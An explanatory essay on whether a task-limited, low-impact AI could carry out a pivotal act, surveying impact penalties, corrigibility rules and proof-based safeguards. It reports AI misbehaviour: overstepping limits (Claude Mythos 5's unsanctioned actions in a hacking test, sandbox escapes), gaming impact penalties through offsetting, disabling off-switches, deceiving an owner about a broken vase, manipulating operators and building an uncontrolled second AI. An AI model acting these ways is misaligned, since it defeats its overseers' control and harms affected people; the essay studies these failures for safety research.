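# Could a task-limited, low-impact AI carry out a pivotal act?

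## What do "pivotal act", "task-limited AI" and "low-impact AI" mean?

"Pivotal act", "task-limited AI" and "low-impact AI" are terms from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves the strategic situation, above all by preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. A task-limited AI carries out human orders, each bounded in space, time and effort. A low-impact AI does its task while changing as little else as possible. Some alignment researchers have hoped to combine the three by having a task-limited, low-impact AI perform a pivotal act. This seems contradictory because a pivotal act has a very large effect, and much of the dispute is about what counts as "impact".

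### Why one safe AI might not be enough

Suppose a careful developer builds an AI powerful enough to be dangerous and keeps it safe, but other developers are close behind, some of them less careful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, discusses this problem in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He argues that the chips that run AI are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. An agreement among the big developers to hold back would only postpone the danger, because better hardware and software would give the same ability to weaker and weaker actors.

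On this view, a harmless AI solves very little. Yudkowsky compares it to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does not stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He calls such things "passively safe", meaning that they are too weak to do great harm whatever they might aim at.

The best data on how fast followers catch up concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight release's score on a common index and counted back to the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four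 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests probably deserve more weight, since a developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

The gap between the large companies is even smaller. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all released models between February and April 2026 that scored between 155 and 160, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released that spring, scored just under 152.

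These numbers fit the worry about speed, and a two-year head start looks generous by comparison. But they cover only public models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. We also can't tell from them how long a follower would take to complete the final steps to a world-destroying AI. Besides speed, the argument requires at least one follower to be careless, and this part is weaker if good safety methods spread as quickly as capabilities do.

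### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to do something big enough to stop the other developers. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the graphics chips on which AI runs. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need, not as a recommendation.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the standard definition: an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dates the entry to 2015 and recalls that the term caught on only in 2020 and 2021, largely through conversations published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. "Pivotal" originally covered any event with an effect that large, including an AI wiping out humanity. Researchers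 then found that they had no precise word for winning moves in particular, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal act" only for good events that settle a win or make one drastically more likely.

The definition is deliberately narrow, because people whose favourite project turns out to matter less than they thought will be tempted to argue that it is still "relevant" through some long chain of effects. Arbital's example is an AI sealed up so tightly that it can only establish whether theorems chosen in advance follow from the axioms of set theory. Using it would not be a pivotal act, because mathematics has many other inputs and the world would be in the same danger the day after. The narrow definition rules out the argument that the AI helps to save the world by advancing mathematics, which helps alignment research. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars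 on the stock market aren't pivotal acts either. A unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

By contrast, an AI could scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside. They might still fail. But nobody else would have any such researchers, so this would change the odds directly instead of adding a little to a large shared effort.

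Arbital also explains the threshold with a deck of cards that contains a few aces. The dealer turns cards over until an ace appears. The aces represent superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. A red ace is a good outcome, and a black ace is a catastrophe. A card that slows the deal by 1% is not pivotal, because the same ace turns up slightly later. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but still not pivotal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though it doesn't end the game.

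Delay alone does not make an act pivotal. Raemon complains that people stretch the term to cover anything that holds AGI back for a few years or decades. A reply under the post sensibly adds that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the extra years to reach a lasting solution.

Another commenter there would rather drop the term, arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions. The commenter also thinks it sends people looking for heroic deeds, when engineers make something like a nuclear power plant safe mainly through many layers of defence. The complaint about the line has some force, because the deck-of-cards example settles the cases of 51% and 90% but not that of a card that moves the odds from 50% to 65%. Defenders answer that many vaguely helpful plans, even combined, may never end the dangerous period, and that the term forces people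 to ask whether theirs would.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The vocabulary for limited AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* set it out, Bostrom sorts advanced AIs by how they relate to the people who use them:

- An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow one.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next.
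- A sovereign acts in the world on its own judgment, possibly in pursuit of long-range goals.

Bostrom holds that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle, for instance, can answer a question with a blueprint that people then build. So the types could ultimately bring about the same things, but their makers try to keep control in different ways.

A task-limited AI is a "genie", an AI that carries out orders, and each of its orders has an end. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the AI must be able to complete each order with bounded effort and resources, and the finished state must not become ever more desirable as the AI puts in more work. "Paint this car pink" can meet these conditions, but "make the world as pink as possible" can't, because there is always something left to paint. The article treats an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, as a special case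 of a task-limited AI.

A task-limited AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can check with its user before and during a task. Its makers can limit its abilities to what its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining to an AI what counts as curing cancer without harming patients, though hard, may be simpler than explaining everything that people value. Still, Arbital suggests the problem might only go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Whoever gives the orders also holds great power for as long as the AI is in use, and faces the temptations that come with it.

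A task-limited AI also leaves the long-range thinking to people, who have to find a short, bounded task that leads to a good future. According to Arbital, the central question for every such proposal is whether there is a pivotal act such that an AI that does that and little else is much safer to build. Without the requirement for a pivotal act, the question would be trivial, because a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is entirely safe.

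### Low impact

A bounded order specifies what the AI must achieve but leaves the method mostly open. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the order is to fill a cauldron, and a growing number of enchanted broomsticks keep pouring in water long after the cauldron has overflowed. A very capable AI could do the same for a coherent reason, because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. Similarly, an AI ordered to paint all cars pink could release microscopic machines that copy themselves and spread paint, and that keep copying themselves after every car is painted. In both cases the AI completes the task, but its other actions cause harm.

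A low-impact AI would have a reason to avoid such methods. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. The paper connects the idea to Yudkowsky's challenge of making an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology, so the AI must be very powerful, but it must use that power only for this task. Low impact is an attractive goal because "change little" might be much easier to convey to a machine than the whole of human values.

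Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score at its task, R is the size of its impact, and μ is a weight that sets how heavily impact counts against success. The product μR is the impact penalty, and the AI picks the plan with the highest total, U. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the same structure for AIs that are scored step by step. At each step, the AI receives its ordinary reward minus a weight times the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state.

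Armstrong and Levinstein add that the task score, u, should have an upper bound, while the penalty should have none. If u runs from 0 to 1, doing nothing has no impact and so scores at least 0 overall. Any plan with an impact greater than 1/μ scores less than 0 however well it does the task, so the AI will never choose it. Without a bound on u, a high enough task score could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

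R is measured against a baseline set by a null action, the "do nothing" option. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. Other designers compare it with a world in which the AI stops acting from now on. Both choices can cause problems, since doing nothing means a crash if the AI is steering a car along a motorway. R also has to pick out the changes that matter, because every action shifts atoms everywhere in its future.

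### The apparent contradiction

With these definitions the puzzle takes only three lines:

1. A pivotal act changes the world greatly.
2. A low-impact AI does not change the world greatly.
3. Therefore no low-impact AI performs a pivotal act.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that low impact "seems to preclude any action of significance", and they spend part of their paper looking for ways around this problem.

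The argument is valid only if "changes the world greatly" means the same thing in both premises, but the phrase could refer to either total impact or side effects. Total impact is all the change an action causes, including the change the task called for. Side effects are only the changes beyond what the task requires. If an AI cures cancer, the millions of lives saved are part of its total impact but are not a side effect.

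A simple penalty of the form above measures total impact, because it compares the whole resulting world with the baseline. Lindner and colleagues discuss an example where this goes wrong. A robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the penalty counts an intact vase as impact, even though that is the result people wanted. The robot's best plan is therefore to lift the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

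If both premises are about total impact, the conclusion follows, and it rules out any AI whose penalty covers the ordered change and whose ceiling is low. If both are about side effects, the conclusion also follows, but the first premise becomes the much stronger claim that every pivotal act must cause great changes beyond the one its operators ordered. Arbital's definition doesn't imply that. It requires a large difference to the long-term future, and whether an act also has large side effects depends on the act. If the first premise is about total impact and the second is about side effects, the conclusion doesn't follow. This mistake is easy to make, since "low-impact" commonly means "with few side effects" while "pivotal" suggests the whole result.

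What counts as a side effect depends on the wording of the order. Closing every chip factory on Earth is an enormous side effect if the order is to disable one data centre, but it may count as part of the task if the order is to make sure that nobody else can build a dangerous AI. In that case, the AI can change the world drastically and still stay within a limit on side effects. Such a limit therefore protects people only as far as the order spells out the changes they are willing to accept.

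## How would an AI be limited to one pivotal task?

An instruction is unlikely to mention every change people would reject, so supporters of task-limited AI do not rely on the wording alone. They would also limit how hard the AI searches for a plan, what it thinks about and how far ahead it looks, and they would make sure people could check its work and stop it. The AI would carry out one pivotal act, or a few tasks that amount to one, and people would decide what happens afterwards.

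In a discussion under Arbital's article on task-directed AGI, Yudkowsky describes a process in which people give the AI a short-term objective. The AI draws up a cautious plan with few unnecessary effects and describes it and its likely consequences. People check the description, let the AI proceed, and look at the results before giving the next order. He contrasts this with a sovereign AI that works out what humanity would want in the long run and brings it about on its own judgment.

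### Why orders might be easier than values

A task-limited AI has four likely advantages over a sovereign, though each depends on a condition. It can ask its users questions, its makers can cap its power, its tasks end, and its goal is easier to specify.

Asking users what they meant helps only if the AI notices that their examples are ambiguous. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of an AI that learns from photographs to tell forests with camouflaged tanks from empty forests. The photographs with tanks all happened to be taken on sunny days, and the others on cloudy days. "Bright picture" fits the data as well as "tank" does and is much simpler, so an AI that always adopts the simplest concept will never ask which one its users meant.

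Any cap on the AI's power must leave it enough to do the task, and a pivotal task may require a great deal. Yudkowsky would have the AI ask before developing any new technology or taking over any new resources.

Giving the AI a task with a definite end makes it safer only if the AI gains nothing from further effort after that point. Otherwise it has a reason to keep acting while people are still inspecting the result.

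Even a simple task can be specified wrongly. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano retells a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot meant to put a block into a slot. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. As Christiano remembers it, the team fixed this by adding data on the position of the robot's joints.

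Yudkowsky thinks it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a task-limited AI, and that developers would find it much harder to know they had succeeded. But he allows that nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting a powerful AI to pursue any specified goal and to keep that goal while it changes itself. A sovereign might then be only 1% harder. This would undercut most of the case for a task-limited AI, because an easier goal is of little use to developers who can't reliably give the AI any goal. Only the cap on the AI's power would still help much.

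### Choosing the plan with the least dangerous thinking

The first developer with a dangerously capable AI may have several ways to stop the others. Under the principle of minimality, also called the principle of least everything, the AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AI from destroying the world, because at that stage every small increase in the AI's power also increases the danger a little. The principle favours the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan has fewer physical steps that look risky.

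Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but models human minds very little or not at all. Such an AI could do most of the work of designing microscopic machines that disable certain chips while thinking only about physics and chemistry. An AI that wrote speeches and messages to persuade the world's governments to agree on a ban would have to model people in detail and choose its words for their effect, and it could use the same skills to manipulate its operators. Persuasion carries this risk even though the microscopic machines are more alarming physically.

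This ranking is open to question. An AI that can design such machines can presumably design weapons too, and people can resist a speech more easily than a swarm of machines. The principle requires ranking kinds of thought by danger, and so far its supporters have argued for their ranking but not tested it.

The same reasoning applies to the AI's own thinking. Searching every field for any way to reach a goal is dangerous, since the search can turn up bribery or hacking as easily as engineering. The developer may not be able to avoid such searches entirely. Under the principle, the AI would run them rarely and only with permission, and the operators would check the results before the AI used them. Its routine searches would stay within one field.

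### Rules for a bounded AI

In 2022 Yudkowsky put ideas of this kind into a list of design rules, which he drafted in an afternoon for a novel he was writing with others. He announced the list in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022) and challenged readers to write a better one before he published his. "Corrigibility" here means an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. In the novel, a very careful civilisation works out how to build a limited AI in an emergency, although it considers building one unwise. The rules are serious, and several come from Yudkowsky's earlier technical writing.

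Painting all the world's cars pink is a good test task for methods of limiting an AI, because it requires action in every country, as many pivotal acts would, but has a harmless goal.

The task must be bounded in space, time, knowledge and effort. An AI told to "paint all cars pink" could spend more and more effort on finding the last hidden car, so the task should instead be something like "paint 99% of the cars on today's registers within two years". Each step within the task must be bounded too. The AI might look for ten members of a category, but never for all of them, and it might stop looking for a strategy after five minutes.

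The AI should also look for adequate solutions instead of the best ones. Searching hard for the best plan tends to produce an extreme one, such as using the fastest possible paint sprayer, and extreme forces are more likely to break other things. A low-impact AI can have the same problem if it tries as hard as possible to reduce its impact to zero. In Yudkowsky's 2016 article, one such AI alters people's brains so that nobody notices the cars' new colour. An AI that accepts an adequate plan would paint the cars with ordinary care and stop. However, rewriting itself into a system that does search for the best plan could also count as adequate, and Yudkowsky lists this as an open problem. One formal attempt at a milder search is the researcher Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random among the better plans instead of taking the top one.

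Another rule is that the AI's utilities, the numbers it uses to score outcomes, should run only from 0 to 1. The AI also should not work with probabilities below about one in a million. If a less likely event still seems to matter to the plan, the AI should stop and report an error. Without these limits, a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomical disaster could outweigh everything else, and the AI might neglect the cars to guard against it.

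Yudkowsky also wants the impact penalty to have an upper bound, while Armstrong and Levinstein want it to have none. A bounded penalty can let the AI accept a risk of catastrophe. Suppose success at the task is worth 1 and the penalty can't exceed 2. A plan that does the task but is certain to cause a catastrophe scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the AI would rather do nothing, which scores 0. A plan that does the task with a 10% chance of the same catastrophe scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the AI accepts it. An unbounded penalty could rule out the second plan too. But then a minute chance of an immense impact could dominate the AI's decisions, and anyone able to threaten such an impact would have leverage over it.

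In the 2022 version, a plan is low-impact if it has few effects beyond those that come with almost any moderate way of doing the task. This rule limits side effects, such as self-copying machines built to do a painting job, but not the change the AI was told to make. Yudkowsky concedes that the rule is much easier to state in words than in mathematics, especially for an AI that learns to represent the world in terms its designers can't foresee.

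Where possible, the developer should give the AI short horizons by splitting the work among separate copies, each planning only for its own stage. One copy might develop the paint, and another might plan the delivery routes. The first copy then has no reason to choose a paint for its effects on later stages. This works only if the task divides into stages with clear end points.

Long-range effects still need to be checked, and under the rules, separate safety questioners do this. One might check whether the paint will poison rivers within a year. It answers yes or no and can raise an alarm, but the planner can't use its answers to improve a plan. Otherwise the planner could search for plans that pass the test whether or not they are safe. Because the questioner doesn't design anything, the developer can let it look further ahead and think harder than the planner.

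Whitelisting means telling the AI what it may do instead of what it may not do. The operators can name a few paints they know to be safe, even though nobody can list every poisonous pigment in advance. Yudkowsky's 2016 article applies a similar idea to concepts. If an AI learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category while 4, 14 and 28 don't, it could settle on "odd numbers", but a conservative learner would choose "odd numbers between 3 and 19". A conservative AI painting cars would leave a doubtful case like a toy car alone, and would use a spray gun instead of nanotechnology if the spray gun was good enough. Christiano objects that this puts the AI at a significant disadvantage to an unrestricted one. That is a serious problem for a pivotal act, since careless rivals wouldn't accept the restriction.

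Switching off the AI does not stop the machines it has already released, so its plans must be abortable too. Yudkowsky defines an abortable plan as one that can turn into a low-impact plan fairly quickly at any time. If the operators press the off-switch when half the cars are pink, the painting machines have to stop along with the AI.

The AI should not model other minds in detail. Painting cars hardly requires this, and an AI that modeled the owners in detail could work out how to talk them out of objecting. Yudkowsky also worries that an AI might imagine hostile minds so accurately that it gives in to their threats, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious. Current language models are poorly suited to this rule because they learn from human writing, and so learn a good deal about how people think.

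The AI should also keep fields of knowledge separate. While it works on the paint's chemistry, it shouldn't reason about its operators. Many of the plans people fear, such as tricking a chemist into mixing something dangerous, draw on several fields at once.

Several of these rules would each stop the self-copying paint machines, so the design doesn't depend on any one of them working. But the rules mostly describe what the AI should be like, not how to make it that way. Yudkowsky writes in his announcement that ideas such as low impact have always seemed easier to propose than to solve.

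### Can an AI follow orders without predicting objections?

Christiano thinks a list of rules is the wrong approach. In a reply to Yudkowsky's announcement, he imagines an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner, clean up and say nothing, make a weak attempt to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out. The owner would rate the first three in descending order, but would unknowingly rate the last one highest. The AI can therefore earn a high rating either by keeping the owner informed or by deceiving the owner completely, with a gap between the two where half-measures do badly. Christiano takes this gap as a sign that corrigibility is a natural category, which an AI could learn without a list of its parts. He admits that he can't define the gap mathematically, and he doesn't think existing ideas for keeping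 an AI on the honest side of it are robust.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued about a similar question under Arbital's article. Christiano prefers an AI that predicts what its user would say if asked. To compare it with a task-limited AI, he starts with any AI that is safe as long as people supervise it, and modifies it to consult a person only occasionally, at random. The rest of the time, the AI predicts the person's answer and behaves as if it had received that answer. Christiano claims that the modified AI can cause a catastrophe only if it predicts wrongly or if the original AI would have caused one as well.

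He thinks constant human involvement would soon become impractical. To make a decision, people may need advice from other AIs, which have to consult people in turn. If every decision requires ten more, a single decision leads to a thousand others three levels down. This objection is weaker for a single pivotal act than for an AI in everyday use, because the operators could make an enormous effort once. It becomes somewhat stronger again if rivals are only months behind.

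Christiano also argues that an AI can't carry out instructions well unless it can already make similarly good predictions about its user. Yudkowsky disagrees, and he expects the AIs that people should build first to be unreliable at predicting their users at the most critical moments. A cautious, low-impact AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI-made burritos on society. He thinks that "avoid needless effects and tell me about the large ones" is much easier to convey than "avoid whatever I would consider harmful".

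They also disagree about what happens when a prediction is wrong. Christiano expects most errors to be harmless, because an AI doesn't need subtle knowledge of human values to predict that users won't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky responds with an example in which only the human can look into a row of ten barrels. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but its balls are white. The error is obvious to the human, but the AI could not have foreseen it from its data.

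In another of his examples, a user would make a vital remark in one round out of a hundred. For any single round, the best prediction is that the user won't make it, so an AI that always acts on the best prediction could leave it out forever. Suppose the AI instead drew its predictions at random with the right frequencies. If the rounds are independent, it would include the remark at least once in a hundred rounds with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, the same as the real user. But it would have to know the right frequency, and it has little to learn this from in an unprecedented situation.

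By the end, the two largely agree that accurate predictions could replace the human, and they disagree mainly about how accurate the predictions would be. For everyday orders, language models have since supported Christiano's view. A chatbot asked for a burrito recipe leaves out poison without being given a list of poisons. But a pivotal act is more like the tenth barrel, because nobody has ever approved or rejected one.

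An AI that can predict an objection may still go ahead. AI agents of 2026 usually stay within the scope of a task, but not reliably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government hacking test. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.2 less prone to breaking out of closed-off computing environments in controlled tests.

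### Later designs with the same aim

Yudkowsky's fictional builders also consider giving the AI a general understanding of corrigibility, so that it would supply any safeguards they had forgotten, but they reject this for an AI built in a hurry. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his whole design, "corrigibility as a singular target", on a similar idea. He wants developers to train an AI whose only goal is to keep its human operators informed and in control. It would obey them in careful, low-impact ways and have no views of its own about how the world should be.

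Older proposals usually gave an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and added corrigibility as a restriction. Harms argues that the two conflict, because an AI that is switched off can't cure cancer. An AI whose only goal was corrigibility would not have this reason to resist being switched off. He also suggests that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers correct its remaining flaws, so that small errors in training would shrink over time. But he sees reasons to expect the opposite too, and does not know which effect would be stronger.

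There is little evidence for this design. Harms proposed a formal measure of corrigibility and later reported that it had failed catastrophically. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody had tested the idea with benchmarks or training runs. He calls the approach extremely dangerous and would much prefer to slow AI development. One danger is that a fully obedient AI would also obey bad operators.

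Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA, relies on proof rather than the AI's obedience. In the original scheme by its designer, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), people write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI will affect and state what must not happen there. The AI then produces a solution, such as a control system for a power grid, and a proof that the solution will stay within those limits. A separate program checks the proof before anyone uses the solution. Users still have to trust the model and the stated limits, but not the AI's motives.

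ARIA has since narrowed the programme. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original 2024 version aimed to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In late 2025 ARIA moved its effort away from the planned machine-learning part. It put a new emphasis on using AI to produce formally verified software, which has a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified, for critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control (ARIA, 2025). ARIA made the change partly because it thought AI might change society sooner than expected, and because information technology gives faster feedback than other fields.

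According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme still aims to build mathematical tools for making AI trustworthy, but the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Proofs are much easier in these fields than they would be for a pivotal act. A proof holds only as far as its mathematical model is accurate, and engineers can model a chip or a program far more completely than a world of governments and rival laboratories that react to what the AI does.

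## Is stopping every other AI project high-impact by definition?

An impact penalty is useless to the builders of a task-limited AI if it forbids the one act they want from the AI. Although a pivotal act changes the world greatly, and so seems off limits to a low-impact AI by definition, whether the penalty forbids it depends on the formula the AI uses to measure impact. Researchers have proposed several, and the same act can score high under one and low under another, depending largely on which alternative world the AI uses for comparison.

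### Distance from doing nothing

The most direct measure of impact is the distance between two predicted worlds. The AI predicts a long list of features, such as temperatures, prices and populations, once for its plan and once for the null action (doing nothing), then adds up the differences to get a penalty. Suppose a rival's AI would destroy the world in five years, and a pivotal act prevents this. Almost every feature after that point differs between the two predictions, because only one world still has cities and forests. The penalty is largest when the act works, so under this measure, stopping every other AI project is high-impact by definition.

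The penalty also gives the AI a reason to let the act fail. Suppose the AI earns its reward when the rivals' data centres shut down. If the rivals rebuild within a month, the AI keeps its reward, and the world soon returns to the course it would have taken. A more thorough shutdown earns the same reward but a far larger penalty. The AI could also shut the data centres down thoroughly and then cancel the effect, perhaps by sending the design of a dangerous AI to somebody new. Researchers call this offsetting. For example, an AI that cured cancer under the same penalty might then kill as many people as the disease would have.

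In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) produced offsetting in a gridworld, a simulated world made of a few squares. They gave a program the same task as the robot with the vase on the conveyor belt, and penalized it for differences between the world and one in which it had never acted. When the penalty for taking the vase off the belt was above zero, the program usually collected its reward and then put the vase back.

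*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The AI is still penalized once for stopping its rivals, but its later actions are compared with leaving the safer world as it is, so bringing back the danger would count as new impact. With every penalty of this kind that Krakovna and colleagues tested, the agent left the vase off the belt.

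The remedy also removes some offsetting that people would want. In an interview with Alexander Turner on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan gives the example of an AI that opens the front door on its way out, so that the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door would count as impact. Similarly, an AI that had shut down a chip factory might have no reason to stop a chemical leak caused by the shutdown.

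A pivotal act can count as low-impact if the AI compares the world with the way it was when people switched the AI on, because preventing the world's destruction keeps it closer to that state than letting it be destroyed would. But the AI would then resist other changes too. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld restaurant in which a belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Under two of the three penalties they tried with this baseline, the program took the sushi off the belt, although this didn't help it reach its goal any sooner. An AI that protected the whole world in this way would stop rival laboratories, but it would also have reason to prevent births and elections.

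The choice of features matters as much as the baseline. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance. Over a billion years, this shifts the planets' orbits and displaces so much mass that killing every human would displace a trivial amount by comparison. Even lifting a finger can alter the weather, delay a conception and so change who is born. If every action eventually changes almost everything, a pure distance measure can't distinguish a pivotal act from lifting a finger. To be useful, the measure must count only predictable changes in things people care about.

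### Counting only lost options

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts the situations that an action puts out of the AI's reach:

d = average over all states x of max(B(x) − A(x), 0)

A(x) is how easily the AI can get to state x from the actual world, and B(x) is how easily it could get there from the baseline world. Both run from 0, for a state it can't reach, to 1, for the state it is already in. Because of the "max", a loss at one state adds to the penalty and a gain at another doesn't reduce it.

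Blocking every other AI project removes options. If the AI destroys the rivals' chips, all the states in which those chips are running become harder or impossible to reach. Whether this counts as high impact depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a hostile AI would otherwise have destroyed the world, the task-limited AI could have reached almost no states from there. Compared with that outcome, a successful pivotal act opens up a vast number of states and closes only a few, so the penalty is small. If the rivals were harmless, the same act would mostly destroy options, and the penalty would be larger, which is what people would want.

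The measure also has a serious gap, because it covers only the AI's options and misses most of what a pivotal act does to people. In one version, the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter, so the AI incurs no penalty for any change it can reverse. Suppose the AI locks the rivals' computers instead of destroying them, and keeps the key. It can still reach every state in which the computers run, so the penalty is zero, even though the change is enormous for the people locked out. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that a very powerful AI can do drastic things and still keep its options open, because it has so many ways to reach any state. A pivotal act may therefore pass as low-impact under this measure.

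### Counting gains as well as losses

Attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The AI isn't trying to achieve these goals, and they may be random. They serve only to detect large changes. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula as:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

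R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. There are n auxiliary goals, and ∅ is the null action. Qᵢ, the attainable utility for goal i, is how well the AI could achieve that goal if it took the action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The weight λ sets how heavily changes in these utilities count.

The vertical bars mean that the AI is penalized for gains in ability as much as for losses. Turner and colleagues explained in 2019 that an AI about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so hiding from its operators would greatly increase its abilities. If only losses counted, hiding would carry no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a baseline of never having acted. The programs penalized only for lost abilities disabled their off-switch, while those penalized for gains as well left it alone. But the researchers warn that penalizing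 gains can also obstruct changes people want.

A pivotal act is such a change, as a small example with invented numbers shows. An AI can earn a reward of 1 by disabling its rivals' chips. Its three auxiliary goals are to make steel, forecast the weather and map the sea floor. Disabling the chips makes forecasting harder, because forecasting needs many chips. The table gives the AI's attainable utility for each goal.

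| Auxiliary goal | After the act | After doing nothing, if a rival's AI takes over | After doing nothing, if the rivals are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make steel | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Forecast the weather | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Map the sea floor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If a rival's AI would take over, the act changes the three values by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7, an average of about 0.53. With λ = 2, the AI's score for the act is 1 − 1.07 = −0.07. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI does nothing, even though the act would save the world. If the rivals are harmless, the changes are 0, 0.5 and 0, an average of about 0.17. The act then scores 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, so the AI disables the chips even though there is no need. If only losses counted, the penalty would be zero in the first case and about 0.33 in the second.

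This result assumes that the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the takeover. The basic formula compares acting now with doing nothing for one step and then acting as well as possible. If the AI could still disable the chips one step later, waiting changes very little, so the penalty for acting now almost disappears.

Turner and colleagues work through the same problem with an off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 point per step, with each step counting 0.996 times as much as the one before. The AI has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points, and waiting one step first is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, 1 point, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. In their experiments, the simple version of the program did disable its switch.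 Comparing the action with a long stretch of doing nothing fixes this, and also restores the full penalty for a pivotal act.

### Whose abilities count?

Turner thinks of impact as a change in people's ability to get what they want, but his formula uses the AI's own abilities as a stand-in. Filan questions this on AXRP, since a broken vase is mainly a loss to its owner, not to the robot. Turner replies that it is hard to specify everything a person can do, whereas the designers already know the robot's possible actions. As long as people can correct the robot and it remains able to do the right thing, its abilities also limit how much people can lose.

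The two versions can give different results for a pivotal act. If an AI has no use for its rivals' data centres, shutting them down may barely change its own abilities. But their owners can no longer train models or run the businesses that depend on them, and a measure of people's abilities would include this loss. The opposite can happen while the AI prepares, because collecting money, computers and access to networks greatly increases its own abilities even if people have not yet lost anything.

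An AI might also avoid a penalty on its growing abilities by building a second AI that it doesn't control. Naiff and Goel summarise work by Armstrong showing that this can work, because the second AI's abilities don't count as the first one's. The second AI could then disable the rivals' hardware. A measure of what people can achieve would still show the loss, whichever AI caused it.

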